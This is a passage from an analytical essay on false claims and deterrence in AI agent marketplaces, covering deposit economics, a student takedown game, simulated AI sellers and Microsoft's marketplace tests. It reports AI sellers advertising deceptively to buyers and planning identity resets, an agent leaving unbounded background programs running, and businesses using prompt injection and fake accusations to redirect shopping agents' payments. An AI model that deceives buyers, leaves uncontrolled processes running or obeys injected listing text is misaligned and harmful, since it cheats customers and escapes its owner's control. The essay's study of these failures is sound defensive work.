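| Ash should monitor a file that each check would alter | Ash started two background programs with no end condition |
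| Ash should compare projects with Flux | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, but sorted out the confusion in about six minutes |
| Each agent should answer the other's messages and add a question | The agents talked for about an hour, then stopped by themselves |

The relay in the last row met all three conditions for a loop. Each agent had to reply, every reply contained a new question, and nobody had said when to stop. Further rounds cost the researcher nothing, because the agents' owner paid for the computing. A competitor could use the same trick to run up a rival's bill, and might not need to talk to the agents directly. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment in which instructions hidden in material an agent read caused endless loops more than 80% of the time.

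Ash and Flux eventually shut down the scheduled tasks that kept the relay going, which the Amazon sellers' software could not have done. But one hour-long conversation is weak evidence that agents will usually stop, and an hour is a long time in a marketplace where each message could be a payment or a complaint.

The background programs could have run for much longer than the conversation. Ash reported "Setup Complete!" and moved on. When a researcher asked what would happen if it did the same for ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create programs that were hard to stop, but it left the two existing ones running and offered to build a larger version. Simple programs like these can't detect that a conversation has become unproductive, as an agent might. The computer's owner could have prevented this by giving every background program an agent starts an expiry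 time that only a person can renew.

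## The economics of filing a false claim

Low costs keep a loop going, and they also make false claims worth filing. Suppose that a false claim stands with probability a and then gains the claimant g. Filing costs c either way. The claimant also puts up a deposit, s, and loses it if the claim fails. The average profit from a false claim is:

ag − (1 − a)s − c

The claimant loses money on average only if the deposit is larger than:

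(ag − c) ÷ (1 − a)

The dollar figures in the examples below are illustrative. Say that a claim that stands is worth $5 and filing one costs a cent. Without a deposit, the claimant makes money if more than one false claim in 500 stands. The deposit that would stop this depends heavily on how many claims fail:

| Share of false claims that stand | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | $4,985 |
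| 99% | $494 |
| 98% | $245 |
| 95% | $95 |
| 80% | $20 |
| 50% | $5 |

If 99 false claims in 100 stand, deterring them requires a deposit large enough that losing it once cancels the profit on the other 99, which is almost $495. A $20 deposit would barely matter, because the claimant would still make about $4.74 per claim. If the enforcer caught two false claims in 100 instead of one, the necessary deposit would halve. Penalties therefore work poorly unless targets dispute false claims or someone else checks them.

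Legal penalties fit the same formula. The judgment against Nicholas Minor comes to about $84,000 for each fake Bungie notice, which would deter almost anyone who expected to pay it. But few false claimants are sued, and those who are can't pay more than they own. A deposit is easier to collect because the enforcer already holds the money.

Several weak checks together can be as effective as one good one. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a framework for personal AI agents, points out that a false claim pays only if every check misses it, and that if the checks are independent, the chance of this is the product of their miss rates. Suppose the enforcer's software misses 90% of false claims, targets fail to overturn 90%, and random audits miss 95%. About 77% get past all three, and a deposit of $17 is enough.

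In practice, however, checks often fail together. Three checks that all depend on the owner noticing a claim give little more protection than one. Most of MediaMuv's victims couldn't see its claims, so YouTube had few complaints to investigate.

### Deposits and honest claimants

Honest claimants also lose some cases, and they forfeit their deposit when they do. If a true claim stands with probability b and also brings in g = $5, it is worth filing only when the deposit is less than (bg − c) ÷ (1 − b), where c is the cost of filing.

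Suppose the enforcer accepts 80% of false claims and 95% of true ones. Any deposit between $20 and $95 then deters false claims while leaving true ones worth filing. With a $30 deposit, a false claim loses about $2 on average and a true one earns $3.24. But if the enforcer accepts only 80% of true claims as well, a deposit below $20 deters neither kind of claim and a deposit above $20 deters both. No deposit can separate true claims from false ones if the enforcer accepts both equally often and they are worth the same to those who file them.

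True claims could even fail more often than false ones. A forger who prepares his paperwork may win more often than a musician who never kept her contracts, and requiring a deposit would then deter the musician before the forger.

*TAO* (2025) proposes a system for checking that a rented AI model did the computation its operator promised. The design of its deposits requires the chance of detecting fraud to be higher than the rate of wrongly flagging honest work. The same condition would apply to warrants, in which a seller backs a claim about its product with a deposit.

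Enforcers can try to widen the gap by asking for better evidence, but this can also be expensive for honest claimants. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) models creditors who may exaggerate what a bankrupt company owes them. If a creditor is owed $100 and claims $150, $100 of the claim is true and $50 is false. The court examines both parts in the same proceedings, so stricter evidence rules that make the false part more expensive to claim can also make the true part harder to prove.

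A deposit also requires money up front. With a $494 deposit, a photographer who found 20 copies of her picture would need $9,880 to claim a total of $100. Even if she had the money and 95% of her claims stood, she would lose an average of about $20 per claim. A large record label could afford the deposits more easily, but it would expect the same loss on claims like these.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a similar problem in online communities, where an entry fee that poor members will pay can be too low to stop rich ones from cheating. In its example, honest members gain about ten points over an average stay, and a member who cheats someone gains one extra point. A fee burdens rich members only a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee therefore has to be more than 100 points to stop the rich from cheating, leaving and paying to join again, but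 a poor member won't pay more than ten.

### The target's decision

A target will dispute a claim if:

chance of winning × amount at stake > cost of the effort + expected loss from retaliation

Suppose a false claim takes $5 from a video's uploader, and she has a 67% chance of winning a dispute, the success rate on YouTube in 2025. Her expected recovery is $3.35. If the dispute takes 20 minutes and she values her time at $15 an hour, it costs her $5, so she doesn't file one. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that disputing leads to the loss of her channel, which is worth $2,000. This adds $20 to the expected cost, so she should dispute only if more than $37 is at stake. A dishonest claimant who keeps every claim below that amount is unlikely to face a dispute from her.

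Husovec (2018), in *The Promises of Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement*, notes that people whose material is removed often have no credible way to get it back, even if they complain. US courts have consistently rejected lawsuits over wrongful removals. Copyright owners use automation wherever it is cheaper, because the harm from excessive notices falls on someone else.

Retaliation can also silence people on other kinds of platform. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a seller deserved it. Users apparently hesitated because they expected negative feedback in return.

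An enforcer could pay the forfeited deposit to the target. With a $20 deposit, the uploader would get $25 if she won, or an average of $16.75 per dispute. That more than covers the value of her 20 minutes, but not the risk to her channel. The deposit would have to exceed $32 to cover both. Protecting her channel during a dispute would do more for her than a modest increase in the deposit, and it would cost honest claimants nothing.

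Rewards for winning also give targets a reason to dispute valid claims. *TAO* makes challengers put up a deposit too to discourage this, but then a target needs money to defend herself. The dispute itself can also be expensive. In *Optimistic Verifiable Claims* (2026), a blockchain design for manufacturing bids, a fully contested dispute costs 7.7 times as much as publishing the original file.

Random audits avoid the problem because they don't depend on the target. If an enforcer audits 10% of claims and catches every false one among them, a $45 deposit is enough, even if no target objects. At $2 per audit, auditing would add an average of 20 cents per claim. Husovec suggests that platforms suspend a sender's access to automated filing if its error rate is too high. Platforms can estimate this rate over many notices more reliably than they can settle each doubtful case, and the threat of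 suspension makes copyright owners pressure the firms that file for them.

### Charging for every claim

An enforcer can also charge everyone a fee to file. Friedman and Resnick observe that a fee has the advantage over a deposit that nobody needs to decide who broke the rules. However, if 99% of false claims stand, the fee has to be $4.95 to remove the profit from a false $5 claim, and that would leave an honest claimant with nothing too.

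A fee works better when honest users value each use much more than abusers do. In email, for example, a letter to a friend matters more to its sender than any one of a million adverts does to an advertiser. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed requiring senders to spend computing time on each message. They rejected a charge in money because they didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a postage stamp.

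Under Dwork and Naor's scheme, the sender's computer would solve a puzzle made from the message, the recipient's address and the time. For example, it might have to find a square root modulo a large prime, which is fairly slow to do but takes only one multiplication to check. As an illustration, they gave ten seconds to solve a puzzle and a hundredth of a second to check it. The sender would need to solve a new puzzle for each recipient, and solving one wouldn't help with the next.

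Ten seconds is a short wait for someone sending a letter, but a computer running all day could send only 8,640 messages, and a million would take 116 days. Recipients could exempt people they knew. Conferences and other organisations with a good reason to write to thousands of people could pay an authority that had a shortcut for solving the puzzles.

Computational postage wouldn't stop a false claim worth $5. If computing time costs five cents an hour, a ten-second puzzle costs about a hundredth of a cent. The puzzle would have to run for 99 hours to use up the $4.95 profit, and an honest claimant with a slow computer would wait even longer. The later paper *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* describes puzzles that reduce this unfairness by depending more on memory than on processor speed. They take only about four times as long on a 233 MHz set-top box as on a workstation whose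 processor runs 13 times faster.

Email providers eventually found another solution to spam. A few large companies, such as Gmail and Yahoo, had enough data to filter most of it with machine learning and track senders' reputations, according to a cryptocurrency course on the site Nakamoto. A big agent marketplace could do the same with claims. Postage might still help against loops, because an agent that files the same complaint a thousand times would pay for each filing.

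### What cheap AI labour changes

AI makes it cheaper to file claims, dispute them and judge them. Who benefits depends on whose costs were the obstacle before.

For two decades, people without lawyers brought about 11% of civil cases in US federal courts, not counting those filed by prisoners. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that this share rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The growth was in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, and there was almost no growth in patent and securities cases. In a random sample of complaints, the share with AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

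The number of cases is still rising. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), people without lawyers filed 41,490 suits in 2025 and another 29,323 by May 2026. Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase, because everyone got the new tools at the same time, which left no comparison group. But it is hard to think of another explanation for such a sudden change in these kinds of cases.

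These are not false claims, and many of the people who filed them presumably had real grievances they couldn't have put into legal form before. But based on the figures, cheaper drafting appears to bring in many more claims, even where filing costs $405.

There is a good case that AI favours attackers by making convincing false claims cheaper to write. If writing one takes a person 20 minutes, and that time costs $5, a claim that gains $5 isn't worth making. If an AI agent can write it for ten cents and 80% of such claims stand, each one earns $3.90 on average. Limits on the number of claims help less than they used to, because applicants can put more into each one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when an institution such as a patent office caps submissions, people who use AI will send denser ones designed to pass, since the extra writing takes them little effort.

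The people who judge claims may also fall behind. Shah and Levy report that by mid-2025, filings and orders in the first 180 days of cases brought without lawyers were 158% above their pre-AI average. Federal courts can't add judgeships to keep up, because only Congress can create them. An enforcer with too much to read checks less carefully, so more false claims stand.

Even a claim that is sure to lose can make money if the target finds it cheaper to settle. If an employer would spend $5,000 to defeat a hopeless case, it saves $3,000 by settling for $2,000. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, Strom (2026) describes people who use AI to sue without a lawyer as a costly new opponent for big law firms. One firm counted a 49% rise in such employment suits in 2025.

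AI agents may help the targets of false claims more than the claimants, because automated claims were already almost free. If the cost of filing falls from a cent to nothing, the necessary deposit in the 99% example rises only from $494 to $495. The target could save much more. If an AI agent can write the uploader's dispute for five cents instead of $5, and she faces no retaliation, she gains by disputing any claim worth more than about eight cents. If half of all targets began to dispute false claims and two-thirds of them won, a third of false claims would fail, and the necessary deposit would drop to $10.

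So far, judges also seem able to reject weak claims written with AI. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied complaints by people without lawyers and compared those whose style suggested AI drafting with the rest. The AI-style complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and they were no more likely to win. Long before AI, from 1998 to 2017, people without lawyers lost 96% of the time, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. If only 4% of false claims succeeded on a platform, a 20-cent deposit would deter a false $5 claim. But some of the people who lost in court must have been in the right, and a marketplace that rejected 96% of refund requests would soon lose its customers.

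The argument that AI agents favor defenders is stronger for small, routine claims that the target can see and safely dispute. These claims were always easy to file but took effort to dispute. But an agent doesn't reduce the risk that a claimant will answer a dispute with a copyright strike, and it can't dispute a claim its owner never hears about. Attackers gain more where a claim used to take skill to write, or where a person still has to decide it.

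Cheaper disputes help only if the enforcer can tell good ones from bad ones. If every target's agent disputes every claim, an enforcer that can't tell them apart will overturn true claims as often as false ones, and deposits will no longer deter false claims more than true ones.

### Starting again under a new name

An enforcer can also punish a false claimant by counting its past false claims against it. This fails if the claimant can drop an account with a bad record and start again under a new one (an identity reset). Christopher Brady and the T-shirt sellers both used many accounts.

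Friedman and Resnick studied this problem with a simple game. In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets two points and the other loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Some players leave after each round and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see the history attached to each name.

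If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. But if new names are free, a cheater can return under a new one and look like a newcomer. Players could all refuse to cooperate once anyone has cheated. In theory this threat keeps everyone honest, but a single malicious player, or one who presses the wrong key by mistake, would end cooperation for everyone.

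A more robust solution is to put newcomers at a disadvantage. They have to cooperate with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. Anyone who takes a new name faces this treatment again, so players have a reason to keep the old one. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer immediately.

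The dues are wasteful because each time an established player cheats a newcomer, the pair gets one point in total instead of two. If 10% of players leave each round, the average player earns about 5% less than under full cooperation, and with 20% turnover, 11% less. Friedman and Resnick proved that when new names are free, no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers therefore have to bear losses because other players might cheat.

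Friedman and Resnick's remedy is to issue each person one permanent pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks the person's real identity but never learns which pseudonym belongs to whom. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature appears on a letter the signer can't read. People could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust anyone who did. Unlike an entry fee, a permanent pseudonym doesn't exclude the poor. In an agent marketplace, the pseudonym would have to belong to the owner, since one person can run thousands of agents.

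### Cashing in a reputation

An agent that can change its name can build a good reputation, use it to commit one large theft, and start again under a new name. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model when this is profitable. Their model is meant for AI agents that trade on blockchains, where identity standards don't tie an agent to a known person, but the mathematics applies to any seller who can start again.

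Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the agent's reputation. The score measures how well customers rate the agent, and the maturity measures how much recent evidence supports the score. Ten good reviews and 10,000 good reviews may give the same score but not the same maturity. Customers give the agent more business when either number rises.

In each period, the agent can either continue honestly or steal part of the money customers have entrusted to it. If it continues honestly, it earns a fee on the business it handles and decides how much effort to put into quality. More effort costs more now but improves its future score. If it steals, it loses any stake it has put up, may have to pay to re-establish itself, and starts again with a low score and almost no history.

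Suppose an agent handles $1,000 a month. Using the percentages in the authors' main example, it can earn a 6% fee, or $60, or steal 70%, which is $700. If it values each month's income at 95% of the previous month's, the $60 a month is worth $1,200 in total, so it stays honest. If it values each month at only 90% of the last, the honest income is worth $600, and it steals. (This assumes that its reputation hardly changes from month to month, and it leaves out the small costs and benefits of starting again.)

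If the impatient agent's reputation improves until it handles $10,000 a month, its honest income is worth $6,000 and the theft $7,000, so the advantage of stealing has grown from $100 to $1,000. Gatta and colleagues show that a better reputation can make an agent either more or less trustworthy, depending mainly on how the amount it can steal compares with the value of its future fees. A marketplace shouldn't assume that its best-rated agents are the safest to trust with large sums.

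A stake can make honesty more profitable than theft. If the agent handling $1,000 a month has to lock up 20% of that amount, it loses $200 when it steals and keeps only $500. If it could have earned 3% a month on the locked money, its honest income falls by $6 to $54 a month. At the 90% rate, that income is worth $540 in total, slightly more than the agent would keep from theft. An agent that cared only about the current month would need a much larger stake, about 61% of its business by the paper's figures, so even an impatient agent's concern for its future greatly reduces the stake needed.

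Even an honest agent pays that $6 every month. The cost also makes extra business less profitable, which gives the agent less reason to work hard for a better reputation. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for an agent that always stays honest, raising the stake never increases the best level of effort and may reduce it. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, held in a form that costs the agent little, such as one that pays interest.

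A stake can also be so large that honest work becomes unprofitable. Suppose an agent earns a fee of 1% of a job's value and has to lock up half that value as a stake. If locking up money costs 3% of the amount, the stake costs the agent 1.5% of the job's value, and it loses money on every honest job. The paper leaves this case for future work but warns that it could push agents towards cheating.

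The penalty also depends on how much of its reputation an agent keeps afterwards. Cheating is more attractive if an agent that is caught can keep its name with a slightly lower score than if it has to start from nothing. AdRev's mistake was to let MediaMuv keep its account after each correction.

This model assumes that an agent is always penalized for cheating, but most false claims go unnoticed. If customers noticed only one theft in 100, losing the $200 stake when caught would cost the agent an average of $2 per theft. The agent would usually keep its reputation too and could steal again the next month.

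## Experiments with human subjects and with AI agents

Formulas like these assume that people and programs file, dispute and cheat exactly when they gain from it. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption in a few experiments, some with students, some with AI agents, and one with AI sellers and human buyers.

### A takedown game for students

Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, turned notice and takedown into a laboratory game for 148 social science students at Tilburg University. One student played the provider, the platform that decides on a notice, and another played the creator whose work the notice was against. A maze replaced the copyright question. The provider had 15 seconds to say whether the maze had a solution, and half of the mazes did. "Yes" meant taking the work down and "no" meant keeping it up.

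Both players started each round with ten tokens, worth 20 euro cents each. A takedown cost the creator four tokens, whether or not it was correct, and cost the provider nothing. But each time a provider wrongly kept a work up, its risk of losing everything it had earned in that set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. A provider with no idea of the answer would therefore do better on average by taking the work down. Keeping it up meant a 50% chance of a mistake, and a mistake meant a 10% chance of losing about 50 tokens, so keeping the work up cost 2.5 tokens on average.

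The creator had twice as long to study the maze and could pay two tokens to object. The computer discarded three in four objections, to imitate how little attention platforms give them. When it passed one on, the provider could reconsider. Even if the provider then always reversed its decision, a creator would end up with an average of five tokens by objecting and six by accepting the takedown.

Everyone played by these rules for 15 rounds. For the next 15, 72 students kept the same rules, and the other 76 could also use an outside dispute body. A creator whose objection failed could pay five more tokens to take the case there. If the body agreed with the creator, it restored the work and made the provider pay the creator eight tokens.

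| After a takedown, the creator | Creator's tokens at the end of the round |
|---|---|
| Accepts it | 6 |
| Objects, and the provider gives way | 8 |
| Objects without success and stops there | 4 |
| Goes to the dispute body and wins | 11 |
| Goes to the dispute body and loses | −1 |

A creator who pursues a complaint to the end spends seven tokens and receives 12 for winning, including the four lost to the takedown. If the provider never concedes voluntarily, complaining is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 7/12, or 58%.

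These are the results for the last 15 rounds:

| | Ordinary rules | With the dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful takedowns, as a share of providers' first answers | 30% | 19% |
| Works wrongly kept up, as a share of first answers | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that creators objected to | 12% | 44% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Provider's average tokens per round | 9.44 | 8.22 |
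| Creator's average tokens per round | 7.24 | 8.19 |

Creators were responsible for most of the 17-point gain in correct decisions. Providers' first answers were wrong 37% of the time instead of 42%, a difference that could be due to chance, and their error rate was 36% after they reconsidered. The other 11 points came from the dispute body, which could act only because creators kept paying to use it. Creators took 90 of the 97 eligible cases to it and won 58.

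Providers improved on the easy mazes, where correct first answers rose from 61% to 74%. On the difficult ones, they were right 55% or 56% of the time under either set of rules, barely better than guessing. A penalty can make a platform examine a case more carefully, but that doesn't help if the case takes more time to judge than the platform has.

The dispute body never made a mistake, because Fiala and Husovec programmed it with the answers, but the result doesn't depend heavily on this. If the body had been right only 80% of the time and the students had behaved the same way, it would have corrected about 46 of the 58 wrong decisions and reversed about six of the 32 right ones. Around 72% of final decisions would have been correct, instead of 75%.

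According to the paper's appendix, the students who later got the dispute body had already reached the right result 70% of the time in their first 15 rounds, without it. They improved by only five points once they had it, which could be chance. But the later mazes seem to have been harder. When Fiala and Husovec tried the mazes on 48 other students, a majority could solve seven of the early ones but only three of the later ones. The 17-point figure is the fairer measure because it compares two groups over the same later rounds.

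Nobody in the game played the claimant. Notices arrived automatically, and half of them were correct. The experiment shows how to get targets to defend themselves (the European Union has since adopted similar dispute bodies), but it therefore can't show whether false claimants would give up once targets did so. The providers also had no way to retaliate, whereas a YouTuber who disputes a claim risks a copyright strike.

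### Sellers who stake money on their claims

A warrant is a claim that a seller makes about its product and backs with a deposit, which a buyer can win by showing that the claim is false. The caterer's agent in the lunch example could put $100 behind its promise of four vegan meals. An honest caterer gets the money back, so the warrant costs it almost nothing, but a caterer who plans to send cheese risks losing $100 on a $300 order. Buyers can therefore learn something from whether a seller offers a warrant, even if nobody challenges it.

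Ratings protect buyers less well, partly because a seller who is about to leave the market no longer needs a good reputation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

Some early tests of warrants concerned news rather than shopping. *Truth warrants* reports three large studies in which social media users could put money behind the accuracy of what they shared. The option improved the quality of the news people shared, and readers judged the news to be more accurate. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) then applied the idea to misleading adverts, in online experiments with buyers and competing sellers.

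In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) used AI models as sellers and recruited 250 people for about 5,000 rounds of product sales. When ratings were the only check on the AI sellers, they began to advertise deceptively to the human buyers. Warrants curbed the deception and, according to Lei and colleagues, raised honest sellers' profits.

This is probably the most relevant of the human experiments for the next few years, when many AI sellers will still have people as customers. But many of the researchers who ran these tests also proposed warrants, and Mehta is also a lead author on the simulation paper by Lei and colleagues. A replication by researchers with no stake in the idea would be very useful.

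### TruthMarketTwin

Lei and colleagues replaced the human buyers with AI agents too. In their simulation, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds, all running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each seller decides what quality to make and what quality to advertise. The platform sets the price at $8 for products advertised as high quality and $3 for those advertised as low. Buyers discover the true quality after they pay, and then rate the seller.

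| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Makes high quality and says so | $4 | $4 |
| Makes low quality and says so | $1 | $1 |
| Makes low quality and advertises it as high | $6 | −$4 |

In half of the conditions, sellers could add a warrant. For a claim of high quality the deposit was $8, and a buyer could challenge the claim for $1. If buyers challenge a share p of the false claims that carry a warrant, the average profit from each of those claims is:

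6 − 8p

An honest sale of a high-quality product earns $4, so deception stops paying once p is above one quarter.

That item-for-item comparison is a little too favourable to warrants. A seller had only $18 a round to spend on production, and a high-quality product cost $4 to make while a low-quality one cost $2, so the seller could make two fakes for the price of one honest product. For each dollar spent, a seller earned $1 by being honest and (6 − 8p) ÷ 2 dollars by deceiving buyers. If a seller runs out of money before it runs out of buyers, deception therefore stops paying only when buyers challenge more than half of the false claims. A seller who can't make the high-quality product earns only $1 per item honestly, so buyers would have to challenge more than five-eighths of that seller's false claims.

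Lei and colleagues ran each condition five times. They also tried three kinds of financial pressure, each of which consisted of a worrying message in a channel where the sellers could talk to each other. These are the average numbers of fraudulent sales per run, with their share of all sales:

| Condition | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure, no channel | 45.8 (13%) | 14.0 (3%) |
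| Message about higher platform fees | 7.4 (1.5%) | 0 |
| Message about a price war | 9.8 (2.0%) | 8.0 (1.5%) |
| Message about a loan payment due in a week | 9.6 (2.2%) | 1.0 (0.2%) |

Without any pressure, warrants cut fraudulent sales by more than two-thirds. This drop is large compared with the variation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third because they made more of the high-quality product, and buyers' total gains nearly doubled.

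In the price war, warrants made little difference. The drop from 9.8 to 8.0 is far smaller than the variation from run to run. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when pressure reduces the margin on honest sales. But the platform fixed all prices, so no margin changed. The sellers only read that competitors had cut prices by 18% to 25%.

In the left-hand column, with ratings alone, sellers who could talk to each other and had just read bad financial news committed about a fifth as much fraud as sellers who had read nothing. This drop is bigger than the one from adding warrants. Lei and colleagues report 131.6 fraudulent listings per run in another set of ratings-only results, nearly three times the 45.8 in the table. If the amount of fraud can change this much for reasons unrelated to deposits, the simulation is a poor guide to how much warrants would help in practice, although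 the direction of the effect is mostly consistent.

### Why the simulated sellers were so honest

Buyers had so much money that every product on offer sold, whatever the seller's rating. A seller who cared only about profit would have made nine fakes a round for $54 rather than four honest products for $16. Ten such sellers would have made 900 fraudulent sales per run. The GPT-4o sellers made 45.8, so they passed up most of the available profit even without warrants. GPT-4o had some reason to be careful, since it was told that buyers had limited budgets and that a higher rating might attract more of them.

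Warrants were also optional, and products without them sold just as well, so a dishonest seller could have left the warrant off and kept the full $6. Warrants should therefore have changed nothing in this market if sellers were rational, as the paper acknowledges in its appendix.

The totals suggest that the deposits themselves had very little effect. With warrants available, the average run had 364.6 honest high-quality sales, 83 honest low-quality sales and 14 fraudulent ones. At a profit of $4, $1 and $6 each, these add up to $1,625.40, exactly the sellers' profit that Lei and colleagues report, with no deduction for forfeited deposits. The buyers' total also adds up exactly without any challenge winnings or fees. The same is true under all three kinds of pressure. Either the fraudulent products had no warrants, or buyers didn't challenge them, or the published totals leave deposits out.

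So something other than losing money probably kept the sellers honest. One possible cause is the wording of their instructions, which in the warrant condition explained at length what happens to a seller who advertises "misleadingly". To test this, a control group could read the same text in a market where nobody ever collects a deposit.

Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their intentions in every round, and kept the answers out of the agents' memory so that the questions wouldn't affect the trading. All the sellers said they would switch to low quality if the market were about to close, and 63% said they would drop a damaged identity for a new one. Lei and colleagues count these answers as manipulation, which is too strict. They asked sellers whether they would "sell Low Quality" when the market was closing, not whether they would lie about it. In the question about identities,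 they told each seller that it had a history of fraud, which may not have been true. The sellers' behavior is better evidence, since they restarted under a new identity about 11 times per run, out of 100 decisions.

### When a false challenge pays

In TruthMarketTwin, a challenge succeeds only if the seller lied, so the simulation does not test whether buyers would make false claims against honest sellers.

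Suppose instead that the verifier, the program that decides challenges, wrongly upholds a share e of the challenges against honest sellers. If the buyer pays the $1 fee win or lose, a false challenge earns on average:

8e − 1

This is positive when e is above one in eight. At an error rate of 20%, each false challenge would earn 60 cents. The average buyer in the warrant condition bought about 36 honestly advertised high-quality products over the ten rounds. If all of them carried warrants, the buyer could make $22 by challenging every one, on top of the $149 it gained from trading. The average seller would lose $58 of its $163 profit if every buyer did this.

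The paper is inconsistent about whether a failed challenge costs anything:

| Part of the paper | When the buyer pays the $1 | Error rate above which a false challenge pays |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory appendix | Win or lose | 1 in 8 |
| Payoffs in the buyers' instructions | Only after losing | 1 in 9 |
| Formula for the buyer's gain | Only after winning | Any error at all |

The agents acted on the instructions, under which a failed challenge cost $1. But in a real market built from the formula, false challenges would be free, so a buyer's agent could challenge every purchase and wait for mistakes.

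False challenges also weaken the effect of warrants on sellers. If buyers challenge everything, and the verifier upholds a share d of the challenges against cheats, a cheat earns 6 − 8d and an honest seller earns 4 − 8e. Honesty pays better only if:

d − e > 1/4

A verifier passes this test easily if it catches 90% of cheats and wrongly punishes 20% of honest sellers. It fails if it catches only 60% of cheats and wrongly punishes 40% of honest ones, in which case an honest seller earns 80 cents a sale and a cheat earns $1.20.

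The dispute fee in the students' game was a much better safeguard against false complaints than the cost of complaining in TruthMarketTwin. In both experiments, a false complaint is profitable when the error rate is higher than the cost of complaining divided by the gain from winning. That threshold is 1/8 in TruthMarketTwin and 7/12 in the students' game, so a creator in the game who knew the takedown was right could have profited from disputing it only if the dispute body was wrong more often than not.

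But the safer fee also puts off honest people, because a creator who is only 50% sure of being right shouldn't complain either. TruthMarketTwin's buyers don't have this problem, since they learn the true quality of everything they buy. A $2 fee would double the tolerable error rate to one in four, and a cheated buyer would still come out $6 ahead after a successful challenge. *Horus* (Shi and Joo, 2025), a protocol for agents that delegate work to other agents, also requires challengers to stake money. Even a modest stake might deter a customer who isn't sure whether there was cheese in the lunch box.

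### Fake credentials in Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace tests whether a buyer's agent accepts a false claim. This step comes before any deposit or challenge, and the marketplace has neither. The results date from October 2025 and cover models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and some smaller open models. Microsoft ran each experiment five times.

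Each simulated customer wanted one to three items, such as a plate of flautas, and one or two amenities, such as live music. A purchase counted as a success only if the business offered all of them. The customer's agent had instructions to find such a business at the lowest price, but it could not look anything up outside the market.

In the manipulation tests, one business added false or hostile text to its own description. In the mildest version, it listed fake credentials, such as "Michelin Guide featured" and "James Beard Award nominated". In others, it invented happy customers or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. In another, it used a prompt injection, text that imitates instructions to the agent, to say that agents must always choose this restaurant. In the most aggressive version, it claimed that the health department had closed a named competitor over E. coli and that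 the FBI was investigating others for card fraud, and it told agents not to contact them. This is much like a false takedown notice, because the business accuses a rival of something serious and the customer's agent penalizes the rival by buying elsewhere.

In Microsoft's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every version of the manipulation, and only the most aggressive one worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompt injection redirected all payments to the dishonest business with GPT-4o and two of the small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. Fake credentials and invented reviews alone also increased the two small models' payments to that business.

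The market had no reviews, and the agents didn't learn from one purchase to the next, so a restaurant could keep calling itself a Michelin favourite indefinitely. In a real market, some customers would complain, and the restaurant might lose its listing. But a false health warning could do harm in one busy evening, before anyone checked it.

### First offers

Every model that completed purchases in Microsoft's test strongly tended to accept the first offer it received. Depending on the model and the type of business, agents accepted the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Microsoft estimates that answering first gave a business a ten- to thirtyfold advantage. The order of the search results had much less effect on the leading models.

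The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The published rates for restaurants are all multiples of one-fifteenth, such as 93.3% and 86.7%, so each model probably made only about 15 purchases. The companion test of search order used three identical businesses. If this test did too, taking the first offer was sensible, because the agents had nothing to gain by waiting.

But hurrying did hurt customers in the larger market. When Microsoft raised the number of search results from three to 100, every model it tested did worse. Claude Sonnet 4's customers lost about two-thirds of their total benefit because the model often contacted businesses that didn't sell what they wanted. Microsoft suspects that a longer list brings in more poor offers early on, and that agents accept them too soon. A dishonest company could exploit this without making false statements if it registered dozens of businesses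 that reply instantly.

Newer models still have some of these weaknesses. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit of AI shopping agents, measured how much extra an agent will pay because of a marketing phrase, and had to correct for a strong preference for whichever option came first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI booking agents, scores a model's preferences only after checking that the model doesn't simply follow the order of the options, because if it does, its preferences about price and quality can't be measured.

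Unverified boasts still sway AI agents too. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) added irrelevant selling points to inferior options and measured how often models then chose badly. In the shopping test, a line such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered accuracy by 18.5% to 24.5% across all the models. In another test, a prestigious affiliation lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 32.5%. These claims are subtler than an order to ignore all other restaurants. A high sales figure is often a good reason to buy, so an agent has to check whether the figure is true rather than learn to disregard it.

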